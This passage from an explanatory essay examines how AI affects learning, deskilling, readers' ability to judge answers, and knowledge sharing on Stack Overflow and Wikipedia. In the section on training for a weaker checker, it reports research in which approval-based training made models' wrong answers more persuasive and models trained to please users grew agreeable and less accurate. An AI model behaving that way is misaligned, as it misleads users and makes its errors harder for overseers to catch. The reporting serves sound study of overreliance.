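Other specialties have much less evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. For their review *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues searched three databases and selected 22 papers, which raised 17 concerns, from weaker physical examination to poorer clinical judgement. Six were based on interviews, and the rest were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. The papers show what doctors and researchers fear, but none compared doctors' skills before and after AI.

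Natali and colleagues also discuss upskilling inhibition, their broader term for never-skilling. In pathology, Nakagawa and colleagues worry that if AI handles all the simple cases, future pathologists will never become familiar with the most common lesions. An interviewee in another study similarly said that doctors' expertise depends more on the number and difficulty of the cases they handle than on their years of service. The argument is convincing, but the review includes no measurements of trainees to support it.

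One older experiment in the review did measure performance: junior doctors read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) less accurately when a computer had labelled them wrongly. This is automation bias rather than deskilling, and the mammography experiment likewise tested only what doctors did when they expected help.

In a 2026 survey of American health-care workers, 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses nevertheless feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI, according to Scientific American. Surveys like this can't show whether the fear is justified, since people may not notice a gradual loss. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that trainees could come to depend on the software, and that it could hide their lack of skill until they have to work without it.

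*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials and found that trainees and less-experienced doctors detect more adenomas with AI. It identifies how well they perform without AI after training as the most important question for future research. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record results with and without AI separately and schedule regular periods with the software off. This would keep doctors practised at working without AI and could reveal a decline, although one doctor would usually perform too few colonoscopies to show a fall of six percentage points.

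## Programmers and pupils: what was learned once the AI is taken away

The trials of AI for trainee endoscopists measured what trainees found with the software running, not how well they would search without it. Researchers have tested performance without AI in programmers and school pupils, by randomly assigning some learners to use AI while they worked, then taking it away and comparing them with learners who had never had it. Learners new to a subject have no existing skill to lose, so a lower score in the AI group mostly reflects never-skilling, the failure to learn a skill in the first place.

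### Learning a programming library

Programmers have to learn new libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, throughout their careers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers two tasks with Trio, a library for the Python programming language that none of them had used. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as fetching one customer's record while it waits for another's. The developers had to write a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run, and then code that fetches records and handles missing ones.

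All the developers could use written instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if they asked. Both groups had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. They then took a 27-point quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors in code, say what a piece of code did and explain the ideas behind the library.

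According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way the gap is large, since the average developer in the AI group did worse than roughly three-quarters of those who had worked without it. But with only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points out of 27. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that chance could easily explain. Four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

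The groups differed most on the questions about finding errors and least on those about reading code. Developers without AI typically ran into three errors of their own during the tasks and had to fix them, compared with one in the AI group. One such error is leaving out "await", which tells the program to run a slow operation and wait for its result. Without it, the operation never runs, and Python prints a warning that puzzles a beginner. A developer who has traced that warning to its cause once will probably recognise the fault again, whereas one who pasted in working code may never have seen it. Shen and Tamkin think this is why the gap was widest on the questions about finding errors, although they had not planned to compare types of question.

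In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), researchers planted a similar fault in an app that novices had built. They removed an "await" and the code that undoes a failed change, so the app still seemed to work as long as nothing went wrong. Novices who had built it with unrestricted AI looked for the fault mainly in the buttons and other visible parts rather than in the code that fetched the data. They could confirm that the enrolment button was there but did not know what happened after someone pressed it.

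### Better and worse ways to use the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| How the developer used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
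| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find errors or check the code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 69 per cent, about the same as the developers without AI, and the other twelve averaged 33. Asking for explanations may have protected learning, but the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the gap could also reflect what they already understood. Someone who already half understood Trio could ask good questions about it, while someone who was lost may have had little choice but to send the assistant one error after another. To separate the effect of asking for explanations from that of prior understanding, the researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen group of developers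 to ask only about concepts.

Anthropic sells Claude as a coding tool, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. The company therefore has little reason to exaggerate the harm. It has more reason to welcome the idea that customers can avoid the harm by using the tool well, and the study's evidence is weakest on that point. Anthropic acknowledges that the analysis does not show that how people used the assistant caused their scores. It also recommends learning modes, including the one in Claude Code.

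These developers typed questions to a chatbot, whereas many programmers now hand whole tasks to agents that write and run the code. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents raise productivity but harm understanding. The results for beginners are more mixed. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites a study of 69 learners aged 10 to 17 in which access to a code generator did not harm learning.

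### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish classrooms

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, conducted in the autumn of 2023 with nearly a thousand pupils in mathematics lessons at a secondary school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic the class had already covered. The pupils then worked through practice problems and took an exam without books or laptops, in which every problem closely resembled one they had practised.

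The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group used only their books and notes. A second group also had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had a tutor based on the same model but with more detailed instructions. The table shows the average scores of the pupils who had only books and notes. For the other two groups, it shows those averages plus the estimated effect of each tool.

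| Practised with | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent. On the exam, pupils who had practised with the chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised with books and notes, a difference of about 5 points out of 100. Pupils who had practised with the tutor scored almost the same as those who had used books and notes.

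An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the instructions for both tools. In one problem, pupils had to find the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. The chatbot's instructions contained the problem and a request to help the pupil solve it. A pupil who asked for the answer would usually get a full solution.

The tutor's instructions also contained the correct answer, 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0, the steps leading to it and some mistakes pupils make, such as taking the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3. The tutor had to ask pupils what they had tried, give as little help as possible at first and never reveal the whole solution. If a pupil had made no progress, the tutor would ask her about the slopes of parallel lines. She would then have to find the slope of the first line, realise that her own line must have the same slope and use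 the point to work out the rest.

The open chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time when researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each practice problem. The results point more towards pupils copying its answers than being misled by its errors. Its faulty reasoning lowered scores on a practice problem without clearly lowering them further on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although pupils should have found them easier to catch. In their messages, pupils most often just asked for the answer.

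If copying was the cause, a more accurate chatbot would not have solved the problem. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so pupils who copied from them would probably get better practice scores and have even less reason to check the working. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of copying from the effect of the chatbot's mistakes, because the tutor both had the right answers and did not give them to pupils.

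Pupils more than doubled their practice scores with the tutor, but they learned no more than classmates who had only books and notes. They still believed they had done better on the exam. The estimated effect on exam scores was close to zero, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. At best, the evidence shows that the extra instructions removed most of the harm, so a school would need a reason other than better learning to pay for the tutor.

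FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, as further evidence that students who use AI for mathematics skip the thinking they would learn from. No journal had reviewed the paper at the time.

### Giving up sooner

Learners can also do worse without AI because they stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). Participants solved fraction problems or answered questions about a passage of text. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fractions experiments, the researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could just type "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem,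 and there was no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer.

| Experiment | Solved: after AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: after AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The researchers point out a flaw in the first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but a participant who could not do fractions could still pass with the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost many of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first, and the difference in skipping was small enough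 to be due to chance.

Participants in the second experiment also reported how they had used the AI. The 61 per cent who mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, and those who said they had not used it at all solved 89 per cent. The comparison group solved only 77 per cent, although it had done much the same work as the people who ignored the AI. Those people were probably better at fractions or keener to begin with, even though the short test at the start had not shown a clear difference. The low scores of the people who asked for answers may likewise be partly due to their ability or motivation before the experiment.

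Most of these participants already knew how to do fractions and are unlikely to have forgotten in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get instant answers come to expect problems to take less time, so working alone feels harder, and that they miss the chance to find out what they can do. A simpler possible explanation is that people were annoyed to lose a helper that could give every answer, and their payment did not depend on carrying on. In the later experiments the researchers also took a sidebar away from the comparison group, but that sidebar had held only general tips or solutions participants had already seen, so few would have missed it.

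*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a much-publicised study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers weaker evidence. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions as they wrote. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which ChatGPT users wrote without it and those who had worked unaided used it for the first time. A writer's brain may well do less when a program supplies the sentences, but that does not show that she has become a worse writer or thinker.

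### When people keep what they learned

The customer-support agents mentioned in the first section, whose AI assistant helped novices most, may have learned from it. The assistant suggested replies during live conversations but sometimes broke down, which let Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond observe how agents performed without it. In *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Tsipursky (2026) reports that agents who had used the assistant kept part of their gains during these outages. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like their stronger colleagues. Tsipursky warns that the evidence is only suggestive and comes from one kind of work at one firm.

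Other workers kept less of what they had gained with AI. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wu and others in which people wrote better Facebook posts and performance reviews with AI's help but did no better on later tasks they did alone. They also cite Wiles and others, who called AI an "exoskeleton" for consultants attempting data science, because the consultants lost their new abilities when the AI was taken away.

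Tsipursky suggests that support agents learned because they could revise a suggested reply, see how the customer reacted and then handle the next case. People may also learn more from AI in jobs where the finished product shows most of the skill that went into it. An agent who has seen the assistant's replies calm twenty customers whose parcels were late has twenty good examples of what she needs to write herself, while a pupil who has copied the equation 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0 has an answer that gives little idea of how to find the next one.

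AI can also help people learn mathematics when it explains the method. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people across four areas of mathematics. People who received ChatGPT's help had a learning gain of 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those who received none. The gains from human tutors' hints did not differ significantly from the gains from ChatGPT's. But getting no help is an easier standard to beat than studying with books and notes, as the Turkish pupils did.

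### What the learner still has to do

AI seems to do harm in these experiments when it does the step the learner is supposed to practise. The Trio developers who let the assistant deal with errors got little practice at finding them. A pupil learning about parallel lines loses little if a calculator adds the fractions for her, but the same calculator would defeat the purpose of a lesson on fractions.

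Designers of guided tutors try to leave that step to the learner. The makers of a tutor for a Harvard physics course told it to reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try each problem first, according to The Hechinger Report. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes a mentoring scheme for disadvantaged students in which the AI was not allowed to give answers and had to focus on strategy and reflection. Its results suggest that AI used this way can help students manage their own learning.

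Such rules work only if learners can't get around them. In the Turkish school, staff watched to make sure that pupils opened only the assigned tool. At home, a pupil who is tired of hints can open an ordinary chatbot in another window. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run of their experiment, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent still did so in the next one, after stricter warnings. A guided tutor may therefore help much less with homework than in a supervised classroom. Liu and colleagues also doubt that such tutors will be enough while other AI systems give complete answers.

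### Narrow skills and short delays

Cash and colleagues expect the harm from AI to stay mostly within the skill that people hand over. They therefore doubt that a child who becomes worse at mathematics by using AI will also suffer the more general damage to the mind that parents may fear. The experiment with Trio fits this view, since developers knew less about one library but showed no sign of having become worse at programming in general.

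Liu's results on giving up would be harder to reconcile with it if they proved general, because people need persistence to learn almost anything. But participants were tested only on the kind of task they had used AI for, either fractions or reading. To test for a broader effect, the researchers would have to give people AI for fractions and then see whether they gave up sooner on an unrelated task.

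It is also unclear how long any harm lasts. The developers took their quiz within minutes of finishing the tasks, the Turkish pupils sat each exam in the same session as the practice, and Liu's participants started the test as soon as they lost the AI. A developer who learned little about Trio that day might catch up the first time she had to fix a Trio program by herself. Or she might keep letting an assistant fix such programs and fall further behind colleagues who had learned Trio properly.

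Some evidence suggests that the effect can last. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting loss in performance. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, found that AI's effects did not differ significantly between shorter and longer periods of use. That does not settle whether the effects last, because a student can use AI for a whole term and still take the test the day after term ends. A second exam at the end of the school year, on the same topics and without AI, would show whether pupils who had practised with the chatbot were still 5 points behind.

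## Can readers tell a sound AI answer from a fluent one?

The Turkish pupils who practised with the guided tutor believed it had helped them on the exam, although they scored no higher than classmates who had only books and notes. Their teachers could check that belief against the marks, but people who read a chatbot's answer at home or at work are rarely tested on it. Even if they have lost no skill, they may be unable to tell whether they understand the answer or whether it is right.

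### Why a wrong answer can feel clear

Suppose the sailor drops an 80-kilogram iron anchor from her boat into a small pond and asks a chatbot what happens to the water level. It wrongly replies that the level rises, because the anchor now takes up room in the water. The answer feels clear to her because she knows every word and can picture the anchor pushing the water aside. But while the anchor was on board, the boat pushed aside an extra 80 litres of water to carry it. On the bottom, the anchor pushes aside only its own volume, about 10 litres, so the level falls.

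To catch the mistake, she would have to ask how much water the anchor displaced before it went in. People tend to look for errors when something puzzles them, and nothing in this answer puzzled her. If she asks for more detail, the chatbot may mention Archimedes and calculate the anchor's volume. Both additions could be true, but they would make her more confident of a false conclusion.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil exposed this kind of confidence. They asked people to rate how well they understood 48 things such as zips and can openers, then to write out step by step how four of them work, then to rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. People also overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures. When a chatbot writes the explanation, the reader doesn't make the attempt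 that would have shown her what she didn't understand.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance as a behavior, such as accepting a wrong output, rather than as a feeling of trust. They think the language of chatbots encourages it, because the output can sound equally confident whether a fact is true or invented. They mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six nonexistent cases that a language model had generated. The lawyers could have looked the cases up but did not.

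References may even discourage checking. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reader who sees them may assume the system has already done the work. Good experience could also discourage checking, since someone who has had forty sound answers about cooking may not hesitate over the next one, about a drug dose. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified, but does not measure it.

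### Judging answers to problems one cannot solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how explanations affect readers who mostly cannot check an answer themselves. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and showed each of them eight answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

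The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either the reasoning that the model had written before answering, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments on both sides.

| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
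|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

No group did well. Overall, between 54 and 60 per cent of the judgements were correct, compared with about 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

In Palod and colleagues' study, readers who saw the model's full reasoning accepted more of its right answers and no more of its wrong ones. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that the reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, but only by 4 points. Each group judged about a hundred wrong answers, so that difference, or even the 7-point improvement from seeing both sides, could easily be due to chance.

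The participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages imply that readers of the full reasoning accepted 43 of 51 wrong answers when they found the reasoning helpful, and 11 of 49 when they did not. This could be because people stop looking for errors once they feel they understand. But readers who have already decided that an answer is right may also be more inclined to call the reasoning helpful.

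Knowing the subject seems to have helped people judge answers more than any explanation did. Among those who saw only the answers, people who said they knew the solution judged 80 per cent of them correctly, compared with 47 per cent for those who said they could not solve the problem. These subgroups were small, but the difference is much larger than any between the five groups.

### Confidence without accuracy

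In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of questions. Without explanations, they were right 61.4 per cent of the time and rated their confidence at 3.21 out of 5. With the model's explanations, they were right 63.4 per cent of the time and their confidence rose to 4.38. The gain in accuracy, about 15 more correct predictions in 700, could be due to chance. Participants saw the explanations in a second phase, so practice may explain some of their added confidence.

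In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people became less sure of their answers when a model's explanation was inconsistent, but their answers were about as accurate.

A model's wording also matters, and its effect may depend on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 45 bilingual people per language saw answers to difficult trivia questions. The researchers estimated the risk of overreliance by multiplying how often models were overconfident by how often people relied on confidently worded answers. The estimate was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English, but it combines two separate measurements and is not a count of mistakes people actually made.

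### Is plausibility replacing judgement?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that readers are experiencing "epistemia", a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluation. A search engine gives its user a list of documents to compare, whereas a chatbot searches, selects and explains in a single answer. The chatbot's user gets "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

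They also argue that language models continue patterns in text and have no internal means of telling true statements from false ones. Many researchers would dispute that, but the claim about readers can be true even if they are wrong about the models. A reader who accepts an answer only because it sounds right has not evaluated it, even if the answer is correct.

In Palod's experiment, the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. If readers went by plausibility alone, and arguments for wrong answers sounded as good as arguments for right ones, the two increases should have been equal. Either the readers did some evaluating, or the arguments for right answers sounded more plausible, in which case plausibility is a poor guide but still somewhat useful. The strongest version of the claim, that readers no longer evaluate answers at all, therefore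 looks wrong.

The experiment may overstate how well readers judge answers, however, because it asked them to judge every one and paid them for doing it well. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mainly worry that chatbots make evaluation optional. To test that, researchers could have people plan a journey with a chatbot that gets some train times wrong, leave the official timetable a few clicks away, and count how many people open it. The lawyers who cited the six invented cases evidently did not check them, but one brief cannot show how common this is.

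### Illusions of understanding in science

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that even scientists, who are trained to check claims, are vulnerable to such illusions. Scientists hope that AI will read the literature for them, stand in for human research subjects, analyse datasets too large for people to handle and judge papers impartially. Messeri and Crockett think that scientists who trust AI in these roles may produce more but understand less.

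One of the three illusions they describe is the illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated with zips and can openers. A researcher might build a model that predicts with 97 per cent accuracy which patients will return to hospital, and believe that she knows why they return. But the model may rely on something that only correlates with the cause.

Under the illusion of exploratory breadth, researchers across a field believe they are considering every hypothesis they could test, when they are considering only those that suit AI tools. If psychologists started studying loneliness with simulated participants, they might stop asking questions that take long interviews to answer, and they could fail to notice because they would have so many new results.

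An AI tool carries the assumptions of its developers and of the people whose data trained it. Scientists under the illusion of objectivity believe that the tool has no point of view, or that it can represent everyone's. For example, a committee that used AI to rank grant proposals might think it had removed favouritism when it had only made the favouritism harder to see.

The evidence is best for the illusion of explanatory depth. Messeri and Crockett cite studies in which people overestimated their own knowledge after searching the internet for explanations, and another in which students did the same after answering test questions with AI. People also reported understanding a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it. The claims about the other two illusions are mostly predictions about what will happen if AI comes to dominate research.

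Messeri and Crockett do not expect better models to solve the problem, because scientists would have even more reason to trust those models. They see less risk when researchers use AI for work they could do themselves, such as code they could write given the time. This fits Palod's finding that people who knew a solution were the best judges of the answer.

In 2026 Richard Shiffrin, Stephen Stigler and Keil argued in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that scientists often overestimate their understanding, with or without AI. They expect easier access to outside sources, including AI, to make this worse. One reply, *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding*, objects that the three mistake the limits of individuals for failures of the whole system. A physicist may overrate her grasp of a detector, for example, but the colleague who built it can correct her. This objection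 is good as long as colleagues know different things, but weaker if they all got their explanation from the same model, which is the uniformity that Messeri and Crockett fear.

Heck (2026) points out in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that every scientific explanation is incomplete, and recommends treating all of them as provisional. Researchers can uncover such illusions by stating their hypotheses precisely and registering their plans before they collect data. These safeguards work equally well on hypotheses from an AI. Stuart is more hopeful and argues in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI* that scientists can use AI to gain practical understanding, meaning skills that help them achieve their aims.

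Cruz (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, extends Shiffrin's worry. She notes that people who use calculators can look up the rules of arithmetic, whereas a language model may give a different plausible answer each time and justify it with nonexistent evidence, and a non-expert would struggle to notice.

### Training models to write for a weaker checker

Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, and people can approve of an answer because it sounds right. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that this training could make a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch without making the model better at the task. Palod and colleagues suspect that the training also explains why one-sided explanations are so persuasive. They cite more recent work in which models trained to please users became more agreeable and less accurate.

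Developers can also reward a model for writing solutions that a weaker model can check. In a method that Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues applied to school mathematics in 2024, a strong model writes solutions and a weaker model estimates whether each is correct. The strong model sometimes has to argue for a wrong answer, so that the weaker model learns to reject such arguments. Ideally, the weaker model ends up accepting all of the strong model's correct solutions, and no argument can make it accept a wrong answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), this training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure.

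Training the model to write easily checked solutions made it less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that Kirchner's model solved 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for one trained only to be correct. Whether easier checking justifies the lost accuracy depends on how well people can check the results. Suppose a reader could spot every mistake in the easily checked solutions and none in the others. Out of a hundred problems, Kirchner's model would give her 60 answers she could rely on and 40 she knew she had to redo. The other model would give her 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, with no way to tell them apart. An engineer calculating the load on a bridge would probably prefer Kirchner's model.

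Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution for the checker without changing the answer. Training rewards the rewriter for convincing the checker when the answer is right and penalises it for being too convincing when the answer is wrong. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.0 per cent for the originals. A single model trained to do both jobs reached only 22.3 per cent, though Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

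They noticed that the rewritten solutions were generally shorter and better organised, but did not test whether people found them easier to check. They count a rewritten solution as faithful if it has the same final answer as the original, so it may reach that answer by a different route. A solution that takes a different route is fine for a reader who wants to know whether the answer is right, but it will not show her how the first model found it.

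### Interfaces that give readers a reason to doubt

Designers can also change what appears around an answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises laboratory studies in which signs of uncertainty reduced overreliance and highlighting based on confidence helped people catch errors. In another study, giving people sources they could check made them less likely to rely on wrong answers. But some measures, such as marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer, often slowed people down and did not reliably help them rely on right answers and reject wrong ones. Readers who become warier of every answer will reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

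If a system gives ten answers, each with an accurate confidence score of 80 per cent, the reader can expect about two to be wrong but does not know which. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and others in which, for this reason, confidence scores did not improve people's decisions, although the scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy.

Another approach is to make readers think before they accept an answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in 2021 that interfaces designed for this can reduce overreliance. For high-stakes decisions, Kasneci and Kasneci recommend having people write a justification in their own words. An interface could also ask for the user's own answer first. If the sailor had predicted that the pond would fall, the chatbot's reply would have surprised her and given her a reason to look for the error. But if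 she had also expected it to rise, the reply would have made her more confident. A reader with no idea how to begin would have no answer to compare with the chatbot's.

The interface could give such a reader the objection, as it did for the group that saw arguments for and against each answer. That group accepted the fewest wrong answers, but still accepted 47 per cent of them. In the anchor example, an argument against the chatbot's reply might mention the 80 litres that the boat had been displacing. But that objection will be missing if the model has failed to account for the 80 litres, and a model told to argue against a correct answer may produce an objection that sounds just as convincing.

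## Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and the model of knowledge collapse

The sailing club's logbook would go out of date if its members took their questions to chatbots. Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions, is a similar but much larger record, and programmers can now ask chatbots instead.

### The fall in posts

Posting on Stack Overflow was already declining when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate ChatGPT's effect. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) therefore compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were programming sites for Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available. The other two were for university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then.

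Within six months, weekly questions and answers on Stack Overflow fell from around 60,000 to 40,000. The weekly total had previously been falling by about 7,000 a year, a rate at which the same drop would have taken nearly three years (the paper says more than five). Compared with the other sites, posting was down by 15 per cent on average over the six months and by 25 per cent at the end. Questions alone fell by about 10 per cent on average, though chance could more easily explain that result. The researchers treat 25 per cent as a minimum because some people on the comparison sites were also using ChatGPT.

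The site has since almost stopped receiving questions, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

These counts leave out deleted questions. Moderators have had longer to delete the old ones, so the real fall is probably steeper.

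Nobody has a good comparison group for the later years, because chatbots became better at mathematics and easier to get in Russia and China. The number of questions on Stack Overflow had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed. Techzine's *What does the drought at Stack Overflow teach us?* reports complaints about moderators who belittled beginners and closed their questions as duplicates. Strict moderation gave people a reason to leave once they had somewhere else to ask, but it can't explain on its own why the decline sped up after November 2022.

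Stack Overflow's chief executive says in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* that "Stack is far from dead". The company also sells a private version to businesses, and Techzine reports that its revenue has grown. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes another executive as saying that the knowledge has not disappeared and that people have changed how they reach it. That is true of the knowledge already in the archive, but the archive cannot cover a fault in software released this year unless somebody adds an explanation.

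### Which questions disappeared?

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no sign that the posts that disappeared were mainly bad ones, since readers' votes on new posts hardly changed. This matters because the profession would lose little if people had only stopped posting questions that the site had already answered. People posting for the first time wrote about 8 per cent fewer posts than expected from the comparison sites, those with 1 to 100 earlier posts wrote over 20 per cent fewer, and those with more than 100 wrote about 15 per cent fewer. Experienced users cut back mainly on answers, perhaps because fewer people would now see them.

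Over three years, the mix of questions did shift from basic to advanced. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the Python language. Basic questions fell from about 33 per cent of the total before ChatGPT to 7 per cent, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent. Basic questions declined most on subjects that people had already discussed at length, where a language model also has the most text to learn from.

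Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but their figures are shares of a rapidly shrinking number of questions. If the shares for Python held for the whole site, advanced questions fell by 86 per cent, from about 16,000 a month in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025. Easy questions fell by a larger percentage.

### Wikipedia's readers and editors

The evidence that ChatGPT has harmed Wikipedia is weaker. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) took popular, recently created articles and asked the model behind ChatGPT to write an article with each title. They compared articles that closely resembled the model's version with those that did not, over the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. Readers have less need to visit Wikipedia for an article that ChatGPT can reproduce, so ChatGPT's effect should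 be larger on the similar articles.

In their first six months, articles that ChatGPT could imitate well had about 29,000 fewer views a month than the trend among articles it imitated badly would predict. They also had about seven fewer edits a month, but that difference could be due to chance. Both gaps arose largely because activity rose on the articles ChatGPT imitated badly and changed little on the others. ChatGPT may have held back growth in the articles it imitated well, or something else may have drawn people to the ones it imitated badly. All these articles dated from mid-2021 or later, and the model's training data ended in September 2021, so the data probably contained little about many of their subjects.

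More recent figures do show a decline in readership. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *اتجاهات جديدة في استخدام ويكيبيديا* (2026), human page views over several months of 2025 were about 8 per cent lower than a year earlier. The foundation, which runs Wikipedia, blames AI, social media and search engines that answer questions directly. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that Google's AI summaries reduced visits to Wikipedia from search by about 5 per cent. Google disputes the measure. Bots that imitate people make all such figures uncertain, and according to the foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026), changes in its bot detection make the exact size of the fall hard to determine.

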